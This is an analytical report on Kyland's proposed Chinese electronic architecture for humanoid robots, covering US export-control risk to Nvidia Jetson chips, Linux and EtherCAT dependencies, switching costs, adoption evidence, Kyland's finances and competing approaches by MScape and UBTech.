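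A cheaper computer would lower the price of a humanoid only slightly. A Chinese article cited by MERICS put the price of Nvidia's Jetson Thor at about 25,000 yuan, or 5 to 8 percent of the price of an average humanoid. The robot would still be far too expensive even if the replacement were free, so the main argument for a domestic architecture has to be security of supply.

### Could the United States cut off Nvidia's modules?

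The risk is highest for the AI computer. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first customers for Nvidia's Jetson Thor, and MERICS considers the industry's strong dependence on Nvidia a risk. MERICS also noted that US export controls had not focused on this type of chip. The controls mainly target the training of large models, and Jetsons are poorly suited to that because they read from memory relatively slowly and cannot be linked together the way data-centre chips can.

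In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on exporting some data-centre chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar products case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The change mainly concerns control categories 3A090.a, for chips, and 4A090.a, for computers that contain them, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

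Nvidia's robot and car computers have been in less restricted export categories. *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, lists an older industrial Jetson under 5A992.c. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) classifies a car computer of the same generation as the Jetson T5000 under 4A994.L. Exporters generally don't need a licence to sell such products to civilian customers in China.

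The newest Jetson is close to the limit, however. The US rules score a chip with this formula:

score = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

The T5000 performs about 520 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 4,160. An H200 scores nearly 16,000. Under the rules adopted in October 2023, a chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres stays out of the strictest category if it scores below 4,800. A successor to the T5000 just 16 percent faster would exceed that limit, and Chinese robot makers could lose access to it without any change in the law.

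On 30 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported that US officials were considering tighter rules for Jetsons. They had not decided which models to cover, but the rules might include the Nano and Orin. Both are less powerful than the T5000, so officials would need a new rule for robot chips. The United States can also cut off a single company by putting it on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to sell it even products that others can buy freely.

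A Chinese chip in the robot would protect production but not necessarily training. Many companies train their networks on Nvidia servers, which they may rent abroad. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around AI hardware limits. A robot maker could therefore have an entirely Chinese architecture and still struggle to improve its AI.

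### Linux and the Russian maintainers

Chinese analysts often present Linux as a similar risk. In the research note recommending Kyland to investors, Meng wrote that Linux had banned 11 Russian kernel maintainers in November 2024, that they could no longer use Linux, and that the same might happen in China.

In October, a senior kernel developer deleted the Russians' names from Linux's list of maintainers, the developers who each review proposed changes to one part of the kernel and pass the good ones on. The senior developer cited compliance requirements, and other developers later explained that the problem was US sanctions on the maintainers' employers. Those removed lost their authority over parts of the official version, but they could still download, change and run the code, because its licence gives everyone these rights regardless of nationality.

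Losing the maintainer role can still create work for a Chinese chipmaker. If the Linux project removed the engineers who maintain the driver for the company's robot processor, somebody else would have to review and accept their corrections. If nobody did, the driver in the official version would gradually stop working as the kernel around it changed, and the chipmaker would have to maintain its own version. Robots using the processor would keep running, but maintaining the driver would be steady work for a small team, because developers make more than 10,000 changes to Linux in each new release, roughly every ten weeks.

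Huawei kept contributing to Linux after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, which suggests that even the loss of a role is not inevitable. The Russian maintainers' employers were under stricter sanctions that restrict almost all dealings with them. Chinese companies would face the same problem if the United States imposed those sanctions on them.

ROS carries even less risk, since its licences also let anyone copy and change it. Meng's own note says so and credits this openness for ROS's popularity. Sanctions could interrupt related services, such as paid support, online storage and early warnings of security flaws. Chinese companies can prepare by keeping complete copies of the software and enough engineers to maintain them, which costs much less than writing a new operating system.

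### EtherCAT's licences and chips

EtherCAT falls between the other two. Beckhoff controls the name and licenses the technology. A robot maker usually doesn't need to negotiate a licence, because the chip supplier already has one and includes its cost in the price of the chip. The main computer can use an ordinary Ethernet port, but each joint needs a chip that supports EtherCAT.

Beckhoff has sold into Chinese factories for many years and has no obvious reason to stop. A cut-off would probably require European sanctions, or US controls on American suppliers such as Texas Instruments and Microchip. Manufacturers could then buy from suppliers in other countries or in China, where Shanghai-based HPMicro sells motor-control chips with licensed EtherCAT functions. EtherCAT is also published in international standards, and the earliest patents, from 2003, should have expired after 20 years. Later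 patents and the trademark could still cause legal trouble for an unlicensed Chinese version, especially abroad.

The table shows what would probably happen if a Chinese robot maker lost access to each technology without warning.

| Technology | Robots already sold | New production | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson | Keep working | Stops when stocks run out | Needs another chip and converted networks |
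| Nvidia servers for training | Keep working | Continues | Slows until other servers are ready |
| Linux and ROS | Keep working | Continues | Needs more in-house maintenance |
| EtherCAT | Keep working | Continues if other chip suppliers can deliver | Possible, with some legal risk |

AUTBUS would reduce the legal risk but could make shortages more likely, because it may depend on a single supplier, while EtherCAT chips come from several companies in several countries. China would gain control over the technology, but individual robot makers could end up with less choice.

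### Is self-reliance worth the cost?

Replacing a foreign technology in advance works like insurance. For a manufacturer, it pays when:

chance of a cut-off > cost of preparing ÷ loss avoided

Suppose, for illustration, that a company sells 5,000 humanoids a year and earns 40,000 yuan on each. Stopping production for six months would cost it 100 million yuan. If preparing a Chinese AI computer costs 20 million yuan and would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off during the product's life is above 20 percent. Given the discussions in Washington, a company could reasonably put the risk of losing access to Jetsons that high. The chance of losing access to the Linux code is close to zero, so even a cheap replacement would be hard to justify on these grounds.

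Combining a Chinese AI chip with Linux and EtherCAT would remove most of the immediate risk with much less work than building a complete new architecture. The government may still prefer a complete architecture, because a long halt in production would hurt suppliers and customers as well as the manufacturer. A working alternative also strengthens Chinese buyers' position, even if few use it, because foreign suppliers have less to gain from threatening them.

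China already has several competing real-time systems for robots and factories, including Intewell, KaihongOS and MetaOS, and the most direct drawback is duplicated work. Meng reports that Intewell works with more than 300 hardware and software products. If three such systems each had to support the same 300 products, engineers would have to test 900 combinations instead of 300, and repeat some of the tests after every important update.

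A smaller group of developers also finds fewer faults and writes fewer tools. Students worldwide learn ROS and publish programs for it, and Chinese companies have benefited as much as anyone. In *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China* (Cheng, 2026), Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, says that Chinese companies excel at engineering built on open-source technology. Intewell can run ROS as a guest, which preserves much of this advantage, but a company that moved all its software to a closed Chinese system would lose it.

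The architecture could also bring in income. Meng estimated that operating systems for a million humanoids would be worth 21 billion yuan, or 21,000 yuan per robot. That is almost as much as the reported price of a Jetson Thor, and it seems high for software that competes with free Linux. The estimate assumes that the operating system accounts for 15 percent of a robot's manufacturing cost, but Meng gives no evidence for that share.

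### Foreign distrust

Chinese humanoid makers also want to sell abroad. If 78 percent of the robots in IDC's six-month count went to the Chinese market, about 5,500 went elsewhere. China's humanoid exports more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to China Electronics News.

A Chinese operating system may deter some of these customers. Humanoids carry cameras and microphones through factories and homes, and researchers found that Unitree's G1 sent regular reports to servers in China without notifying its user. MERICS warns that China's policy of joining military and civilian technology may make it harder for robot companies to avoid ties with the armed forces or police. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened a national-security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery, which can lead to tariffs.

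From model year 2027, US rules for cars bar certain software for internet connections and automated driving if its developer has close enough ties to China, even when nobody has found a fault in the software. If the United States applied the same principle to humanoids, a robot with Kyland's architecture would be harder to sell there than one running an American or European system. LimX would then need a second version for export and would have to pay to develop and test both.

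The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies equally to all suppliers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to report a security flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, new products must also meet security requirements throughout their design and support period. Kyland's certified development process should help meet these requirements, as would publishing a full list of the robot's software and letting European laboratories examine the code. These steps would let buyers check the product, but they would not satisfy a government that objects to Chinese ownership itself.

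## Will robot makers adopt it?

LimX appears to be the only robot maker that has publicly shown a humanoid with Kyland's architecture. In their launch statement, the two companies mention no purchase and no plan to use the architecture in the robots LimX sells. Other manufacturers have to decide whether adopting it is worth rebuilding much of a robot that already works.

### What does a manufacturer have to change?

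A manufacturer that replaces only the AI chip can keep the robot's joints, cables and balance controller, but replacing the whole architecture affects nearly everything between the cameras and the motors.

| Part | Main work | What the manufacturer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Joint electronics | New motor-drive boards with an AUTBUS chip | Motors, gears and probably joint sensors |
| Drivers | Intewell versions for devices the motion controller uses | Linux drivers for cameras, if Linux runs as a guest |
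| Control software | Move it to Intewell and adjust it to the new timing | Most of the mathematics |
| AI models | Convert them for the new processor and test them again | Training data and usually the original networks |
| Safety evidence | Repeat the stop, fall and fault tests | The list of hazards, with additions |

The joints need the most new hardware. A knee needs a much larger motor drive than a wrist, so a humanoid may have five or six different drive boards. Engineers have to redesign each one and test it for heat, vibration and electrical noise. Many manufacturers buy complete joints, and their suppliers may not want to develop an AUTBUS version for a few hundred robots. Manufacturers also have to keep spare parts for the robots they have already sold.

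Control software is hard to move to the new architecture because engineers tune a balance controller to the delay between a command and the movement. A neural controller usually learns in a simulator that imitates this delay. If the new bus is faster and shortens the delay, the robot may at first walk worse, and engineers may have to retrain the controller.

Safety tests don't carry over either. For example, engineers have to measure the arm's stopping distance again after changing the vision program, operating system and bus.

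Changing all the parts at once is also harder than changing each one separately, because faults are harder to trace. If a robot starts to stumble after engineers change only its processor, they can compare it with the old robot. If they also change the operating system, bus and tools, there are 16 possible combinations of old and new parts (2⁴). Some of these can't be built, but the engineers may need to try several before they find the cause. A whole architecture therefore requires more engineering skill from the robot maker than a single chip does, as Securities Times noted.

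A careful manufacturer would probably change one layer at a time. Kyland's annual report describes its Intewell-based controllers as compatible with several communication protocols, so a robot maker might first run Intewell with its existing EtherCAT joints and leave AUTBUS for the next model. Switching costs much less for a company designing its first humanoid, because it has no old boards, software or test results to replace.

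### Small batches and unnamed customers

Kyland had attracted some commercial interest before the launch. According to its annual report, eight leading makers of industrial robots and machine tools had stated an intention to buy its operating system by the end of 2025. A stated intention is weaker than an order, and industrial robots and machine tools don't have to keep their balance as humanoids do.

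Kyland's strongest evidence of adoption is still the small-batch shipments it announced in July 2026. Yicai reported that the company called them the start of industrial use.

"Small batch" could mean five sets or several hundred, and the shipments may include samples that customers are only evaluating. Answering questions on an online platform for investors on 31 August, Kyland confirmed that deliveries were still in small batches. It said the number of customers, the number of sets and the value of the sales were trade secrets, according to Yicai.

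No orders for the architecture appear to have been made public since the launch, nor any workplace where a robot uses it. Kyland exhibited it at an automation conference in Beijing that ended on 1 November. The company's text about the event on CNFOL describes the architecture and its safety tests in detail but names no robot customer. Kyland promotes itself actively and would probably announce a large order if it could, though customers may have asked for secrecy, as competing robot makers commonly do.

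### One alliance or two?

Kyland has also announced three industry groups for robot architectures in 2026.

| Month | Name | Partners named |
|---|---|---|
| April | Consortium for domestic robot electronic architectures | Shenzhen Robotics Association, Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, UBTech |
| August | International Advanced Intelligent Robot Electronic Architecture Alliance | Moore Threads, AgiBot, UBTech |
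| September | Alliance for domestic embodied-robot electronic architectures | Tsinghua University, AgiBot, LimX, Moore Threads |

The August and September alliances may be the same body, but public reports don't confirm it. TMTPost reported that Kyland and its partners founded the first at the World Robot Conference on 19 August. Securities Times reported that the second was founded in September, under a name that has "domestic" where the first has "international". Moore Threads and AgiBot appear in both membership lists, but the lists are incomplete, so a company missing from one may still have joined.

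The April consortium and the August alliance are slightly more likely to be one body that changed its name than two separate bodies. The best evidence is Securities Times's history of Kyland's partnerships, which includes the consortium but not the alliance. Ziniu News also leaves out the alliance, but its article follows much the same text, so it adds little evidence. Counting the two separately could exaggerate Kyland's support.

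In either case, membership is weak evidence of purchases. Tsinghua is a university, and Moore Threads would supply chips, not buy the architecture. Of the named partners, only UBTech, AgiBot, LimX and the Beijing center are likely to build humanoids with it. Kyland has invested in LimX and the Beijing center, according to its annual report. An order from UBTech or AgiBot would be much better evidence of demand, because neither is known to have Kyland as an investor.

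### Half the cost and 60 percent less power?

Manufacturers might accept the work of switching if it saved them enough money. Kyland's 2025 targets for merging the brain and cerebellum were to cut the architecture's cost by about 50 percent and its power use by more than 60 percent, but these targets had no published baseline.

Kyland has since become less specific. It wrote in its annual report that the merged design effectively solves the high power use and short battery life of traditional robots, but gave no figures. The companies' launch statement and the longer Securities Times report don't mention cost or power savings.

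Merging two computers is unlikely to halve the cost by itself. If the AI computer costs 25,000 yuan, the reported price of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, and the motion computer costs 5,000, removing the motion computer saves 17 percent of the total. To save 50 percent, the remaining computer would have to cost only 15,000 yuan, so two thirds of the saving would come from a cheaper processor. A manufacturer could get that part of the saving by buying a cheaper Chinese computer and keeping Linux and EtherCAT.

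Even if the full saving is real, a manufacturer has to sell enough robots to recover what it spent on switching:

robots needed = cost of switching ÷ saving per robot

A robot maker that saves 15,000 yuan per robot would need to sell about 1,330 robots to recover a switching cost of 20 million yuan (an illustrative figure). UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, more than any other company, according to the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *从“造壳”到“造脑”* (2026). At that rate, it would recover the cost in about 15 months. A company that sells 200 a year would need almost seven years, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

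Cutting the electronics' power use by 60 percent would reduce a walking robot's total power use by much less, because the motors use most of its energy. If the electronics draw 75 watts and the whole robot draws 500, the cut saves 45 watts and lets the robot walk about 10 percent longer on one charge. With the same saving, a robot that stands still and draws 200 watts would run 29 percent longer. Either gain would be useful, and Kyland could check the saving by measuring the power use of two robots doing the same task.

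### How much does Kyland earn from robots?

In its annual report, Kyland divides its 2025 revenue of 980 million yuan into four product types, with no separate line for robots.

| Product | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | Share | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial networks | 566 | 58% | −14% |
| Operating systems and software | 172 | 18% | +22% |
| Smart controllers | 145 | 15% | +118% |
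| Industrial solutions | 97 | 10% | −40% |

Robot sales most likely fall under operating systems or controllers, which together brought in a third of Kyland's revenue. The robots' share must be far smaller. Kyland attributes the growth in controllers to chipmaking machines and traffic-light computers, and its operating-system customers include the defence, medical and railway industries. In June 2026, TMTPost reported that Kyland had listed robots among the uses for its technology, along with driverless tower cranes and electricity substations.

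Robots would remain a small business for Kyland even if it won a leading customer. Kyland sold 7,070 controllers in 2025 at an average of about 20,500 yuan. If UBTech had put one in each of the 1,079 humanoids it sold that year, Kyland's sales to it would have been about 22 million yuan, or 2 percent of Kyland's revenue. Joint chips and software licences could add to this. By comparison, UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids reached 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026).

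Kyland's revenue fell by 28 percent to 100 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, and it lost 40 million yuan, according to its quarterly report. A first-quarter loss is normal for Kyland, which earned almost half of its 2025 revenue in the fourth quarter. But without one-off gains the loss would have been 86 million yuan, compared with 57 million a year earlier. The quarter ended before Kyland announced its robot shipments, so these figures can't show whether the shipments brought in much money.

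Kyland's finances matter to a robot maker because it would depend on Kyland for new chips and software fixes for as long as its robots are in use. Kyland made a profit of 83 million yuan in 2025, but only 17 million without one-off items. Much of the difference came from a rise in the estimated value of its shares in other companies. Customers owed it 909 million yuan at the end of the year, nearly as much as its annual revenue.

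The operating-system subsidiary is in better shape, with a profit of 72 million yuan and 390 million yuan in new investment. However, Kyland must buy back the investors' shares under certain circumstances, so it records the investment as debt and the interest on it as an expense. Kyland had 794 million yuan in cash and does not appear to be about to fail, but its finances leave limited room to subsidise a robot business that grows slowly.

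In its annual report, Kyland lists risks including late payment by customers, falling profit margins as competition increases, and official reviews that can change the price of its defence products. The risk most relevant to robots is new technology. Kyland warns that its operating systems and controllers are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and may reach the market more slowly than it expects. It lists no risk specific to robots, perhaps because they are still a small part of its business.

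### Changing one part at a time

Competitors offer Chinese robot makers ways to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers without replacing everything at once.

MScape, the Shanghai company that sells robot computers with either Nvidia or Chinese chips, treats the two as complementary. Its founder, Sun Bo, said that the Nvidia-based N series lets customers start quickly with familiar tools, while the T series brings more of the system under Chinese control, CCPIT reported. In August 2026 MScape added the T300 "brain" and the T81 "cerebellum" for humanoids, so it still offers separate products for the two jobs that Kyland wants to merge. Sun said the goal was not "100 percent localization".

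MScape has also disclosed more about its sales than Kyland has. It says that more than 200 customers have installed its products in batches or placed small-batch orders, and that its largest order was for over 1,000 units. These figures cover all its products, so customers may have bought mostly the Nvidia version.

UBTech is taking a slower route with a larger possible reward. On 11 June 2026, UBTech and the Chinese chip designer MetaX agreed to set up a joint company in Wuxi to develop a processor for robots. Each owns 35.01 percent of the company, which has registered capital of 100 million yuan, according to Securities Times. The partners plan to send the first design to a factory in the second half of 2027 and start mass production in 2028. Cailian Press reports that UBTech will keep using its current computers in the meantime.

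The venture has a ready customer in UBTech, which can test the chip in its own robots. But it needs large sales to recover its costs. A cost of 100 million yuan comes to about 93,000 yuan per robot if spread over 1,079 robots, which is several times the price of a Jetson Thor, and 10,000 yuan per robot if spread over 10,000. Designing an advanced chip often costs more in total than the venture's registered capital, so the partners may have to raise more.

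| Route | What it replaces | Status | Customers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyland | Operating system, bus, tools and AI processor | Small-batch deliveries | None by name |
| MScape N series | Robot computer, still with Nvidia chips | On sale | Over 200 for all MScape products |
| MScape T series | Robot computer, with Chinese chips | New models in August 2026 | Included in the same total |
| UBTech and MetaX | AI processor | Mass production planned for 2028 | UBTech is a part-owner |

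Robot makers can combine these routes. UBTech joined Kyland's consortium in April, started the chip venture in June and helped found the alliance in August. It could eventually run Intewell on its own chip. Its choices suggest that a large manufacturer wants several options and is in no hurry to commit to one supplier.

For most established manufacturers, the gradual route looks better. It starts with the AI computer, the part they are most likely to lose access to, and leaves joints that already work unchanged. Kyland's best prospects are probably companies designing a new humanoid, companies it has invested in, and suppliers to state-owned customers that prefer Chinese software.

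### What the industry still wants to see

The unnamed industry insiders who asked for more operating data also told Securities Times that a domestic architecture has to be better on reliability, developer support and total cost. The newspaper's coverage is generally favorable to the project, which makes these reservations more significant.

Kyland has a good record for reliability outside robotics. According to its annual report, it has shipped 5.26 million devices, some of its equipment has run on the Qinghai–Tibet railway for 15 years, and its products work for more than 100,000 hours on average between failures. A humanoid contains many such parts, however. If it has 30 joint boards and one computer, each with that average, and it stops when any of them fails, the average for the whole robot is:

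100,000 hours ÷ 31 ≈ 3,200 hours

At 16 hours a day, that means the electronics alone would fail about once every 200 days. Falls, heat and constantly bending cables, which a railway switch in a cabinet isn't exposed to, could make failures more frequent.

Far fewer engineers know Intewell than know Linux and ROS, so a robot maker with an unusual fault would often have to ask Kyland for help. In 2025 Kyland cut its research and development staff from 667 to 570 and its research spending from 303 million to 270 million yuan. It would have to hire again if many robot makers needed help switching to Intewell at the same time.

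The total cost includes more than the hardware. Kyland's operating-system customers typically pay first for custom work and then for licences, and the business has a gross margin of 73 percent. Linux and ROS have no licence fee, though a manufacturer still has to pay engineers to maintain them. A fair comparison would include the cost of hardware, licences, engineering time and repairs over the robot's life, but Kyland hasn't published one.

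Operating data may be the hardest thing for Kyland to get, because manufacturers want to see it before they buy, but Kyland needs robots at work to produce it. LimX could provide the first data. Twenty robots working 16 hours a day for six months would accumulate about 58,000 hours. At one failure every 3,200 hours, their electronics would fail about 18 times, which would be enough to estimate the failure rate and find the weakest parts.
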